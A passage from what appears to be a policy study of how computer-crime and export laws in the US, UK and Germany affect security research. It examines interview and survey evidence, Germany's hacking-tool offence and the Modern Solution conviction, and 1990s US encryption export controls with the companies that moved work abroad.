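### What the interviews add

In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) conducted in-depth interviews with 36 researchers who had faced legal risk under American or British law. These interviews covered 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post by the advocacy group disclose.io.

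Everyone in the sample was included because of an experience with legal risk, so the sample can't show what percentage of researchers in general have abandoned work. But Park's call for interviewees, *Research on legal risk experiences*, covered good experiences as well as bad ones, including cases where a researcher only had to think seriously about the law and nothing more came of it.

Some interviewees had abandoned projects, and others had withheld findings or avoided whole areas of research. One withdrew a conference talk: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on, often because they felt a duty to report a flaw that could hurt people. The interviews show how researchers made these decisions, which the surveys mostly miss. Researchers learned, sometimes too late, that a university's lawyers represent the university, not them. People who had worked in both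 academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Some threats ended as soon as the researcher's own lawyer replied, which suggests that some abandoned projects would have survived with a few hours of legal help.

Even the professionals, who hear about cases that never reach a court or a newspaper, told the interviewers that they lacked a complete picture. This is a reason to treat all the figures above with caution.

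None of this evidence suggests that researchers emigrate. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, their summary of the study for the legal site Lawfare, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) describe people who abandon work, hoard flaws, quit the field or persevere, but nobody who moved to another country to continue. The closest they come is reporting participants' advice to be aware that laws differ between jurisdictions. Moving might not help much anyway, because, as Park and Albert warn, American law can still cause trouble for researchers who live abroad. One respondent to the 2017 survey did treat distance as a defence, inviting the company to sue "a private person in Russia", but that respondent was already out of reach.

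### Prosecutors and company lawyers

When Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked about fear of legal action, they gave a cease-and-desist letter and a civil lawsuit as examples. Respondents may also have had prosecution in mind, but it was not one of the examples. So the 26% who dropped or changed a project reflects legal pressure in general, and we can't tell how much of it is due to criminal law.

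In the interviews, civil law seems to come up more often than criminal law. Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers named contract law most, "by far", because ordinary research often breaks the terms of service of the system being studied. The CFAA, section 1201, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud followed, in that order. They also report that a threat does harm even when the claim is weak and the company never follows it up. The DataBreaches figures look similar. Of the people who reported legal threats, 69% had received a formal demand or letter, while only 8%, about five people, reported a federal investigation.

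But the number of times interviewees mentioned a law doesn't measure its effect. Few of them had dealt with the police, but the consequences for those few were much worse. One participant had spent many months in custody, and another described emailing people to warn them of a security incident and then having officers arrive with machine guns. *Above the Parapets* also reports that courts later overturned the convictions of more than one participant. The British act was also bound to come up less often than contract law, since it mainly worries people with some connection to Britain, while nearly every online service has terms of use.

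The two kinds of law also overlap. One respondent to the 2017 survey reported that a manufacturer's legal team had threatened several lawsuits and an arrest under the CFAA in the same dispute. A company cannot arrest anyone, but the existence of the crime made its letter more frightening, so a criminal statute can deter research even when nobody is prosecuted.

This overlap makes it hard to predict what would happen if a legislature abolished the offence. Suppose ten researchers each drop a project. Four fear only a contract claim, two fear only prosecution, and four fear both, and either fear alone would have stopped them. Six of the ten would tell an interviewer that they feared prosecution, but abolishing the crime would bring back only two projects. None of the studies included a question about which fear would have been enough on its own.

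British evidence could in principle show the effect of criminal law more clearly, because the Computer Misuse Act creates crimes but gives companies no right to sue. In the 2020 survey by CyberUp Campaign and techUK, 80% of respondents had worried about breaking the law while researching vulnerabilities or investigating attackers, and 58% of researchers said the act had been a barrier to them or their colleagues. In CyberUp Campaign's *Bringing the UK’s cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023), ten of the 14 threat-intelligence researchers who answered were at least occasionally concerned that they might breach the act. Respondents estimated that they had abandoned or never begun about a third of their threat-intelligence investigations and over a third of their vulnerability research because of this concern.

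That last estimate comes from people who answered a campaign's questionnaire about a law it wants to change. If it were reliable, it would be the most important number in this area, because it measures work lost to a criminal statute. The 2020 survey reached its 46 respondents largely through the two organisations' newsletters, mailing lists and social media. The 2023 survey had 79 respondents, and many questions drew 20 answers or fewer. CyberUp does not say in the 2023 report who paid for it, but the security company NCC Group describes itself in *Now is the Time to CyberUp* as a founding member of the campaign, and firms like it would gain from reform. CyberUp also overstates what its data imply. It concludes that the benefits of British vulnerability research would be "at least three times as significant" under a better law, but if the law prevents a third of the work, removing it would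 raise the total to one and a half times its present size.

### British claims of work lost abroad

The British surveys also contain the plainest claims of relocation. CyberUp argues that firms based in more permissive countries can gather intelligence that British firms can't, and then sell it in Britain. Eleven people answered the 2020 survey on behalf of organisations. Five knew of reports by overseas competitors that would have been impossible to write in the UK. Three were sure they had lost contracts to companies abroad, and another three were sure they had not. Several said they left certain kinds of work to foreign competitors.

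This would be displacement even if no analyst moved abroad, and it is plausible for threat intelligence, which customers can buy from anywhere. But if the foreign firms would have produced the same reports regardless of British law, no research moved abroad, and British clients only lost a possible second supplier. CyberUp also lists the United States among the more permissive countries, alongside France and Israel, which is surprising given how many American researchers say the CFAA chills their work.

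The 2023 report makes the much bolder claim that Britain may have lost about 16,850 security workers to competitors in more permissive jurisdictions. In its publicity, the CyberUp Campaign compared this to losing twice the staff of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. The estimate is based on 17 respondents, three of whom said their organisation had lost 50 or more employees in this way. CyberUp applied that share, 17%, to all 1,979 firms in the sector, which gave 337 firms, and multiplied by 50.

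The result cannot be right, because the organisations in the survey were far larger than the average firm, with about 28,000 employees each on average. *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2023* (2023), a report for the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put employment in the whole sector at 58,005, which works out at about 29 people per firm. CyberUp's calculation implies that hundreds of firms each lost more people than the average firm employs. For an organisation of 28,000, losing 50 people is less than 0.2% of its staff. A worker who joins a foreign competitor may also do so without leaving Britain.

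CyberUp's estimate of lost business has the same flaw. Six of 20 respondents said their organisations had lost contracts or customers to non-UK firms because of the act. CyberUp extrapolated from this 30% to 594 affected firms and £3 billion of "revenue at risk", close to 30% of the sector's revenue. The £3 billion figure would be correct only if each affected firm stood to lose all its revenue.

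By January 2026 the numbers had grown. The CyberUp Campaign told Parliament in its *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) that failure to update the law could cost £4 billion and lead to the departure of more than 18,400 professionals. The campaign was now warning of future departures, whereas in 2023 it had described them as something that might already have happened.

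Official statistics show little sign of an exodus. The sector grew from 46,683 full-time-equivalent jobs in 2020 to 69,589 in 2025, and its exports more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, according to the same government department's figures, compiled by the accountancy body ICAEW. Growth alone does not refute CyberUp, because the sector might have grown faster without the act. In the latest year it added only about 2,300 jobs, or 3%, the slowest rate since the series began in 2018, Digital Watch reports in *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK*. But the act has been in force throughout, so it can't easily explain why job growth varied from year to year. Most of these jobs don't involve the kind of research that the act restricts, and a few hundred vulnerability researchers could leave the country without visibly changing the total.

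## Research kept secret: Germany's hacking-tool offence and undisclosed flaws

Critics of analysis offences often warn that research will go "underground", a word people use for three things. Researchers may do lawful work but keep the results to themselves for fear of trouble, as some respondents to the 2017 survey did. They may break the law and hide their identity, for example by publishing under a false name. Or they may secretly sell their findings to a buyer who wants them to stay unknown.

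Different ways of going underground do different amounts of harm. If a researcher keeps quiet about a flaw, the maker cannot fix it, and an attacker may find it later. If a researcher breaks the law but publishes anonymously, the maker and the public still get the warning. A secret sale is usually the worst outcome for the product's users, since the buyer may plan to attack them. Moving a website to a foreign server counts as relocation rather than going underground, because anyone can still read the site.

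Germany's hacking-tool offence, section 202c of its criminal code, is a good test of whether criminalising analysis drives research underground. In 2007 German security specialists predicted that it would, and several said publicly how they were responding.

### What section 202c forbids

Section 202c took effect on 11 August 2007. It applies to anyone who prepares to get into specially protected data without authority (section 202a, up to three years in prison) or to intercept data in transmission (section 202b, up to two years). The preparation must consist of making, obtaining, selling or passing on passwords that give access to data, or computer programs whose purpose is to commit one of those crimes. The maximum sentence under section 202c was originally one year. It is now two, according to the text of the law quoted in a position paper on its problems by Partei des Fortschritts (2024),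 a small German party.

The word "purpose" caused most of the trouble. Administrators use the port scanner nmap to check their own networks, but intruders also use it to choose targets. Germany was implementing the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, but the German text omits the Convention's restriction to programs designed "primarily" for crime and its express exclusion of authorised testing.

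The government's explanations were not consistent either. As the Federal Constitutional Court recounts in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the government first said the bill could cover a program even if crime was only one of its purposes. When the upper house of parliament then asked whether the bill protected people who used such tools in good faith, the government replied that the bill did not cover dual-use tools, meaning those with both honest and criminal uses. Parliament passed the wording unchanged, so this assurance appeared in the parliamentary papers but not in the statute.

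### What people took down or moved

Stefan Esser, a specialist in the security of the programming language PHP, ran the Month of PHP Bugs in March 2007. For it he wrote exploits, short programs that prove a flaw is real by taking advantage of it. On 10 August he removed them from his website. SecurityFocus's *German anti-hacker law* (2007) reported that he thought reasonable prosecutors would probably leave researchers alone, but that the government's promise not to punish hired testers was "not written down in the law".

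In September 2009 a researcher with a Harvard blog tried to download one of the exploits and found Esser's notice in its place. The blogger feared in *Repercussions of bad German laws on security research* (2009) that some Germans were now "publishing underground only", but named nobody who was. Esser had acted openly, keeping the exploits online for months and then withdrawing them under his own name with an explanation.

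Others did much the same. Thierry Zoller, an engineer at the German security firm n.runs, took down a Bluetooth hacking tool he had written, according to Dark Reading's *Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law* (2007). The research group Phenoelit closed its German site before the law took effect. The site had offered a list of default passwords for network products, password-guessing programs and exploits for SAP's business software. Phenoelit moved these files rather than hiding them, but reports differ on where. They went to the Netherlands according to a SecurityFocus report, reposted as *German sites close, as anti-hacking law arrives* (2008), and to an American site operator according to Dark Reading.

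Michael Rossberg, who led the development of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks on Apple computers, quit in late July. He asked people elsewhere in the European Union or in the United States to continue the work, according to Engadget's *KisMAC dev calls it quits* (2007). Geoffrey Kruse, who had worked on the program for years, took over, and the developers planned to reopen the website in the Netherlands. Online commenters thought the loss was small because the program had gone a long time without a real update. Whether this case counts as abandonment or relocation depends on whether one counts developers or projects.

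Benjamin Schieder maintained ROCKate, a privacy package based on the anonymity network Tor. On 6 July, the day the bill cleared the legislature, he announced that he would probably never write another line of its code and invited others to take it over (Schieder 2007, *End of ROCKate soon*). Another developer on the mailing list, who signed himself Steve, replied that he would fill the gap with a similar package, probably hosted in Germany. He expected to "stand the heat" and would move the package only if Germany objected. When a third subscriber suggested that a privacy tool had nothing to fear, Schieder conceded that he might be "a bit paranoid".

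Evidence that companies left is much thinner. Rasch (2009), in *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one*, reports that numerous security companies "announced their relocation out of Germany", but he names none of them. The named moves are of websites and single projects. Wegener (2008), a consultant who also worked at a security institute in Bochum, listed the migration of websites among the law's effects, citing the hacker site thc.org as an example, and called the migration unnecessary. Thomas Dullien, head of the German firm Sabre Security, told Dark Reading that his analysis tool was fairly safe because it contained no exploits, though he would have to avoid selling it to "dodgy" customers.

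The Constitutional Court's file contains one change of employer. The head of a German firm that tested clients' systems told the court that he had left for a Swiss company doing comparable work, but his new job was at its German branch. A count of specialists lost to foreign firms would include him, though he had not left the country or changed his line of work.

The law also put off at least one visitor, as Sklyarov's arrest had done in the United States. HD Moore, the American creator of Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, told Dark Reading, "I'm staying out of Germany."

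### Two years without a prosecution

Felix Lindner of the Berlin firm Recurity Labs had advised lawmakers against the text. In August 2007 he told Dark Reading that it would "drive the good people out or into the underground". Other specialists also expected German exploits to go underground, and did not expect the law to hurt the existing black market.

By June 2009 nobody had been prosecuted, according to Rasch, a former US federal prosecutor. The nearest thing to a case came from people trying to provoke one. In September 2007 the online magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint against the federal office for information security, the BSI, over a password cracker called John the Ripper, according to a paper on the site of the Linux conference Chemnitzer Linux-Tage (2007). Prosecutors in Bonn rejected the complaint on 8 October, and TecChannel objected on 31 October, according to Wegener.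 (Rasch reverses the roles and treats the magazine as the suspect.) Around the same time Michael Kubert put security-testing software on his own website and prepared to report himself, hoping for a ruling.

On 18 May 2009, the Constitutional Court declined to take up complaints from three people because none of them was at risk of breaking the law. One was the head of the testing firm, who obtained real malware from hacker forums for its tests. Another was a Berlin professor who gave students tools such as nmap and knew that a few had misused them. The third was a private Linux user who feared that installing nmap was a crime.

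First, the offence covers a program only if somebody wrote or altered it with the intention of committing one of the listed crimes. That intention must be visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough, so the offence did not cover nmap. Second, even if a program qualifies, the person handling it must intend a computer crime, or at least foresee one and accept it. A tester who downloads malware to check a client's system with the client's consent has no such intention, so the offence did not cover the head of the testing firm either.

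This reading removed much of what people had feared in 2007, but not all. The testing firm had its clients' consent, so the reasoning offers little protection to someone who probes a stranger's system. The court also did not address the substance of the password provision, which covered Phenoelit's list of default passwords, because the complainant who challenged it gave no arguments. Partei des Fortschritts still claims that testers who keep lists of common passwords are technically breaking the law. This probably goes too far, since the section requires that the person be preparing a crime, but the 2009 decision doesn't settle the question. Esser's notice was still up four months after the ruling, either because he did not trust the decision or because he had not updated the page.

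The tools themselves stayed easy to find. The professor said he handed them out in his current teaching, and others could download them from his homepage. The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, told the court that the law had not significantly restricted criminals' access to malware, which they could get from the internet and from foreign sources. Rasch also thought the law had not reduced the spread of hacking tools in Germany or anywhere else. The club and Rasch both opposed the law, and neither gave figures for downloads or tools.

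There is also no good count of German security research before and after 2007, so nobody can say whether the law slowed the field's growth. But the field did not go silent. Lindner, who had predicted that good people would leave or hide, was one of four people named on the Chaos Computer Club's statement for the constitutional case, *Stellungnahme anläßlich der Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen den § 202c StGB* (Kurz, Lindner and colleagues, 2008). The club discussed the ruling at its public congress in 2009. The Bochum institute, known as HGI, has since published *White Hat Hacking in der Forschung*, which warns that researchers who report a flaw can face prosecution and asks for the law to change.

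But open activity of this kind is weak evidence about the work the law restricts. One recent project at CISPA, a large German security research centre, analysed the wording of more than 165,000 published descriptions of vulnerabilities, which requires no break-in. Researchers can publish more each year while avoiding tests on live systems, and a count of papers would not show this.

Rasch's finding also covers only the first two years, and prosecutors may have used section 202c after that. At the Chaos Computer Club's 2019 congress, the defence lawyer Ulrich Kerner gave a talk on the section that promised an example from practice (*Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB // Reality Check*).

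### A conviction for getting in

The best-known German conviction of a person who reported a flaw came under the access offence, section 202a, which parliament had tightened in the same 2007 act. In June 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a fault in Modern Solution's software for one of the company's customers. The software connected small online shops with large sales platforms. It contained a plain-text password, the same for every customer, to a database with the details of about 700,000 shoppers.

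The programmer told the company about the flaw and then, with a blogger's help, made it public. Modern Solution fixed it and reported both men to the police. Prosecutors dropped the case against the blogger, but police searched the programmer's home in October 2021 and took his equipment.

A local court in Jülich at first refused to try him because it found that the company had not effectively protected the data. The regional court in Aachen overruled it, holding that a password was sufficient protection. He was convicted in January 2024, and after the appeals he had to pay a fine of 3,000 euros and the legal costs. On 15 September 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear his complaint without giving reasons, according to Scherschel's *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*, published by the German technology site heise online.

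The parties disagreed about whether the data was "specially secured" and whether it was "intended for" him. The defence argued that the customer had received the software with the password inside, so the programmer had looked only at what his client was entitled to see. Many specialists thought that a password anyone could read in a downloadable file was itself the flaw. The Jülich judge replied that protection is sufficient if it is "not easy for everyone" to get round. Modern Solution had told the police that the programmer wanted to harm it because he was developing a competing product. He denied this and insisted that he was only looking for the fault. One prosecutor cited the decompiler on his computer, a program that turns finished software back into readable code, as a sign of dishonest intent. The Constitutional Court had said in 2009 that section 202c does not cover tools of that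 sort, but section 202a concerns access to data, whatever tool is used.

According to the Aachen court, the programmer could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he saw other people's data. Instead he took screenshots, which became decisive evidence against him. Researchers would normally send screenshots to a company that doubts a report. Had he noticed the password, logged in and told nobody, Modern Solution would probably never have learned his name. His conviction therefore gives other researchers a reason to keep quiet about what they find. Scherschel's *Modern Solution* notes that some security researchers responded to the case by saying they would not report flaws in such a situation, but it does not give a number.

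The law has changed little since, though successive governments have promised reform. According to heise online's *Bundestag report*, parliament's research service concluded that people who test systems without the owner's consent are generally liable in Germany, while France, the Netherlands and Austria are more welcoming. In August, Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German society of computer scientists, still complained that sections 202a to 202c prevent outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly.

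### Stockpiled flaws and offers to buy them

The best evidence that researchers hide findings concerns American and British law. Some of the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed had found vulnerabilities and told nobody because they feared the consequences. Pisaniello and colleagues call this "stockpiling". The flaws stay unfixed, and the researcher holds information that others would steal or buy.

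One interviewee said a stranger had offered a large sum for the stockpile and the researcher's silence. The researcher thought hard about the "life-changing money" but, by their own account, did not sell. *Above the Parapets* reports that three interviewees received such offers, some from parties they could not identify. A buyer who also pays for silence presumably wants the flaw to stay open, but the unidentified buyers could have been criminals, governments or the makers of the products.

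These accounts show how a flaw found lawfully and kept quiet can end up being sold in secret. A researcher who reports a flaw has little left to sell once the maker fixes it, but one who is afraid to report it still has something a buyer wants. The accounts do not establish that anyone sold a flaw, though a researcher who had would be unlikely to admit it in an interview. *Above the Parapets* claims that stockpiling is happening "at scale", but three offers, in a sample of researchers chosen for their legal troubles, cannot support that claim.

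Researchers also keep flaws secret for reasons other than criminal law. Companies that accept reports of flaws often require the researcher to agree to terms first. Schneier's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* summarises a talk in which Kendra Albert argued that such agreements silence researchers while leaving companies free not to fix anything. Outsiders cannot tell whether a finding was kept secret because of one of these contracts or for fear of prosecution.

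### Why hidden research is hard to count

Outsiders normally see only the flaws that researchers publish, so they can't tell from a fall in that number whether researchers are finding fewer flaws or withholding more. Suppose that researchers in some country find 100 flaws a year, publish 90 and withhold ten. A new offence takes effect, and the next year they publish 60. They may still be finding 100 and now withholding 40, or they may still be withholding ten and finding only 70 because they have given up some of their projects.

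The difference matters to everyone who uses the products. In one case, 40 flaws are known to people who might be robbed, bribed or persuaded to sell them. In the other, 30 flaws that researchers would have found stay unknown until an attacker or another researcher finds them. The same statistics could be cited to argue that the law drove 30 flaws underground or that it ended the work on them.

Some forms of hiding leave traces, such as reports without the researcher's name. In the survey by Doe and Whittaker, 74% of the 90 security researchers put their names on their reports, and about 23 did not. Some of these used their organisation's name, which is ordinary practice in many firms. But one researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." A sharp rise in the share of researchers leaving their names off after a new law would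 suggest concealment, but the survey covers a single month, so it can't show a change over time.

Secret research can also become known when somebody else finds the same flaw. Felten and Halderman had kept quiet about the Sony BMG rootkit for a month, which became known only after Russinovich had published. Such overlaps should become more common as AI systems search for flaws. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Developers had fixed 97 of those vulnerabilities when Park and Thomas were writing. A researcher's old notes would prove that they had known about a flaw before an AI system found it, but only if the researcher chose to show the notes.

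For the rest, the evidence depends on people talking, usually years later and on condition of anonymity. This skews the German record in particular. Esser, Rossberg and Schieder are in the record because they announced what they were doing. A German who went on writing exploits in August 2007 and shared them only with friends would not appear in these sources or in any prosecution, so Lindner's prediction about the underground may have been partly right. The public record supports only the narrower claim that the law led some people to withdraw tools and others to move them to foreign servers, while the best-known critics went on working in Germany under their own names.

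## Research moved abroad: US export controls on encryption

Germany's hacking-tool offence led some people to move websites and individual projects abroad. American export controls on encryption are a much better test of relocation, because they gave whole companies a reason to have work done abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until January 2000, an American could write and sell a strong encryption program throughout the United States, but risked prison for sending it to most other countries without a licence. A foreigner could often write an equivalent program and sell it almost anywhere, including to Americans.

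### How encryption came to be licensed like a weapon

In the decades after the Second World War, governments and armies bought nearly all encryption equipment, so the United States put it on its list of munitions. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a company needed a State Department licence to export encryption products. The licence had to name the product and the actual customer, which did not suit software sold through dealers, and getting one could take weeks or months. Officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Whitfield Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography, the basis of secure internet commerce, and both he and Susan Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that had fought the controls.

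Under the US controls, "export" included disclosing encryption software or technical data to a foreign person, as well as shipping it abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001). An American could therefore break the law by discussing advanced cryptography with foreigners in the room at a conference in Chicago, or by posting a program on a website. The controls thus made some analysis a crime as well as regulating trade. In *Dubois' correspondence*, the defence lawyer Philip Dubois gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

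Officials judged commercial software largely by the length of its key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 1992 deal with the software industry gave quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. Trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long. Customers around the world came to expect 128-bit keys, which take 2^88 times as long as 40-bit ones, far beyond any computer.

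In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The move brought limited relief because his order exempted encryption from Commerce's usual requirement to consider whether foreigners already sell a product. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys, a condition the government dropped in 1998. On 14 January 2000 it lifted most of the remaining controls. Companies could then sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost any country after a technical review, and programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government.

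### The Zimmermann investigation and three lawsuits

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, in early 1991. That June somebody posted it on the internet, and it quickly spread around the world. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for at least two years. He maintained that he had not put the program online, and in January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without charging anyone, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They gave no reason. The prosecutor, William Keane, told the Washington Post that there was "no change in law".

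MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in a typeface that a computer could scan easily, and the government did not object. Officials treated printed code as speech and the same code on a disk as a device, which led to two lawsuits. The State Department let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but refused him a licence for a diskette containing the code, and a federal court in Washington upheld the refusal. Peter Junger, a law professor, could send a textbook chapter containing code abroad but needed licences to put encryption programs on his website. He sued and lost in 1998, but in April 2000 an appeals court held that source code is protected speech and sent the case back to the lower court.

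Daniel Bernstein sued over the right to publish his own encryption code, which he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with him. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the new export rules came out before the rehearing. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code, so the courts never settled whether the old rules were constitutional.

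Neither Bernstein nor Junger had applied for a licence for the code in dispute, so a count of refusals would include neither of them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records that officials handled 1,094 encryption applications in fiscal year 2000, denied nine and returned 243 without a decision. The denial rate of below 1% is weak evidence that the controls were mild, because the looser rules applied for most of that year and people who expect a refusal seldom apply.

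### How companies had the work done abroad

The controls applied to Americans and American code even outside the United States. Hecker (2000), *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, describes the rules at the end of 1999. They covered technical assistance on encryption that Americans gave to foreigners. A foreign program that contained American encryption code needed American permission to be sent to a third country. Even a program with no encryption of its own could fall under the rules if it was designed to call another encryption library. Frank Hecker, who worked on the Mozilla web browser, concluded that there was essentially no legal way to export encryption source code electronically.

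But the rules did not cover a program that foreigners wrote abroad without American code or help. Greg Broiles, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, explained in January 1999 that they "don't prohibit offshore development, as long as US persons don't participate". Another subscriber reported that his employer's outside lawyers had taken a stricter view two years earlier, saying that the rules also applied to a foreign subsidiary wholly owned by an American company.

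C2Net, a California company, sold Stronghold, a web server with strong encryption. Its president, Sameer Parekh, wrote in 1997 that all development and all sales to foreign customers took place outside the United States. In Linux Journal's *Interview with Sameer Parekh*, he explained that the American staff handled marketing, wrote the manuals and did only a little testing, because testing was "too close to the export issue". C2Net could move its programming abroad by hiring foreigners, but moving abroad would not have freed Parekh himself from the controls. When a critic questioned whether he could legally run the business from Anguilla, in the Caribbean, he agreed that he would have to renounce his American citizenship.

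RSA Data Security, a leading American maker of encryption software, did something similar with the government's approval. In January 1999 it opened an office in Brisbane to get around the export limits and to hire two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, according to Linux Today's *Wired: Down Under and Out of Reach*. Since 1995 Young and Hudson had been giving away SSLeay, an encryption library that many other programs used, including C2Net's server. The fullest account is Vin McLellan's *RSA Down Under* (1999). McLellan consulted for RSA's parent company, though he writes that he did not know the inside details.

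The Commerce Department's condition was that the work use no American technology or staff. According to McLellan, Young and Hudson spent months proving to American examiners that they met it. When they could not document a foreign source for a piece of SSLeay, Young rewrote it from scratch. RC4, a cipher invented by RSA's Ron Rivest, caused particular trouble. Young rebuilt it from conference proceedings available to any technical library, and RSA's engineers then produced Rivest's original code to show that the two versions differed. RSA paid its Australian office to redo work it already had in California. A count of foreign products would include the result, although much of the effort only replaced code that RSA could not export.

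Open-source projects divided the work the same way, without a company in charge. Netscape published its browser's source code in 1998 with the encryption removed, and a team led by Young and Hudson quickly put strong encryption back. When the two joined RSA, other volunteers formed OpenSSL to continue SSLeay. McLellan writes that American law barred Americans from that kind of international work. Linux Journal's interviewer compared C2Net's method to that of Free S/WAN, a project for encrypting internet traffic whose American organisers also kept the programming abroad.

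Young and Hudson, however, were already in Australia and had started SSLeay without an American employer. They also had an advantage unrelated to exports, because RSA had patented its public-key method only in the United States, and an American who gave away a similar library would have needed RSA's permission. The export controls gave American companies a reason to hire Young and Hudson and kept American volunteers out of the projects, but didn't cause the two Australians to write encryption software in Australia.

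Once the rules changed in January 2000, Mozilla no longer had to leave encryption to volunteers abroad. Hecker (2000) reports in *Mozilla Crypto FAQ* that the project released source code for its security features on its own site the next month. The code still lacked the RSA method because of the patent. RSA Security gave up the patent that September, two weeks before it would have expired, and developers then began an open-source version of the missing part. Export controls had kept this work out of the United States, but the patent alone would have kept some of it out.

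Many American companies responded mainly by weakening their products instead of moving abroad. Netscape and Microsoft sold foreigners browsers with 40-bit keys. Diffie and Landau argue that this also weakened security at home, because a separate, stronger domestic version was expensive and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. The controls therefore left people they were never meant to affect with weaker products.

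### Stewart Baker's objection

Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer and former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, doubted that RSA had gained much by moving to Australia. Australia also had encryption controls, and its government worked closely with Washington on them. He compared the move to "moving from Minneapolis to Chicago because you don't like cold winters", which was "quite possibly an improvement but not exactly a solution". He suspected that RSA's real motive was commercial.

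McLellan replied that the Australian rules covered encryption on disks and other physical media but not software sent over the internet, and that successive governments had been unwilling or unable to extend them. A public site at the Australian Defence Force Academy offered a version of PGP for download.

Still, Baker was partly right. In June 1998 Robbie Costmeyer, the defence official in charge of these controls, publicly suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under Australia's Weapons of Mass Destruction Act. The press ridiculed him, and the communications minister described the country's policy as an opportunity for local firms, though he added that the government had to keep law enforcement in mind. RSA also needed an Australian licence to sell its new product, and got one after long negotiations. After moving abroad, RSA therefore still depended on a government's permission. The Australian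 government was friendlier, but a change of minister or policy could have led it to withdraw that permission.

Companies gained more by relocating if other governments' rules were much looser than American ones. The United States tried to close this gap through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement under which 33 countries coordinated their controls on arms and sensitive technology. In December 1998 its members agreed to control mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. McLellan predicted that many members would interpret this loosely. Diffie and Landau say that European governments turned against American policy after learning more about Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption trade among its members and with several close partners.

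McLellan also reports that a senior Irish official credited Ireland's relaxed encryption policy with attracting more than 400 foreign companies. That would be relocation on a huge scale, but the claim is second-hand, and Ireland's low taxes were also attracting foreign companies.

### What the product counts show

The most quoted evidence that the controls drove encryption abroad is a series of product counts. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, ran the first from April 1993 to December 1997 and found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the foreign count to 805 products from 35 countries, led by Britain and Germany. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry campaign for looser controls, partly funded the update.

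Hoffman and colleagues found the additional 149 products in three weeks by writing to mailing lists, reading buyers' guides and searching the web. They describe the products as new to the market since December 1997, but some may have been older products that the survey had missed. Five came from Seguridata, a Mexican company founded in 1996, and these account for all of Mexico's rise from one product to six.

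The 1999 study also can't show whether foreign products were gaining on American ones, because nobody systematically recounted the American products. The foreign count had grown by 23%, and Hoffman and colleagues expected the American count to have risen too. If it had also grown by 23%, it would have reached about 1,180, and the foreign share would have stayed at 41%.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They found 865 products, including 546 from outside the United States, 304 from inside it, and 15 they could not assign to a country.

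| Survey date | Foreign products | US products | Total | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 1,619 | 41% |
| May 1999 | 805 | not recounted | unknown | unknown |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 865 | 63% |

The foreign share of encryption products was about 41% (656 of 1,619) while the controls were in force and 63% (546 of 865) sixteen years after the government relaxed them. If the controls had been the main reason foreigners made encryption products, the share should have fallen once Americans could compete freely. It rose instead, so something other than the controls must have been increasing it. A large foreign share in 1997 or 1999 is therefore not enough to show that the controls caused it.

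Very few of the products from 1999 reappear in the 2016 data, so the data give little support to the idea that the controls gave foreign companies a lasting head start. Former employees could have carried their skills to new companies, but neither survey tracked people.

The comparison is also rough because the two surveys used different methods. Trusted Information Systems collected products for more than four years, when many were sold only by mail. In 2015 and 2016, Schneier and colleagues asked readers of a security blog for suggestions, checked lists on Wikipedia and searched app stores. They found that 44% of the foreign products were free. The American count fell by 68% and the foreign count by 17% between the 1997 and 2016 surveys, although far more people used encryption in 2016. Schneier and colleagues warn that both the 1999 and 2016 counts are lower bounds, but they believe there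 really were fewer products in 2016, because the internet let customers anywhere obtain the same ones.

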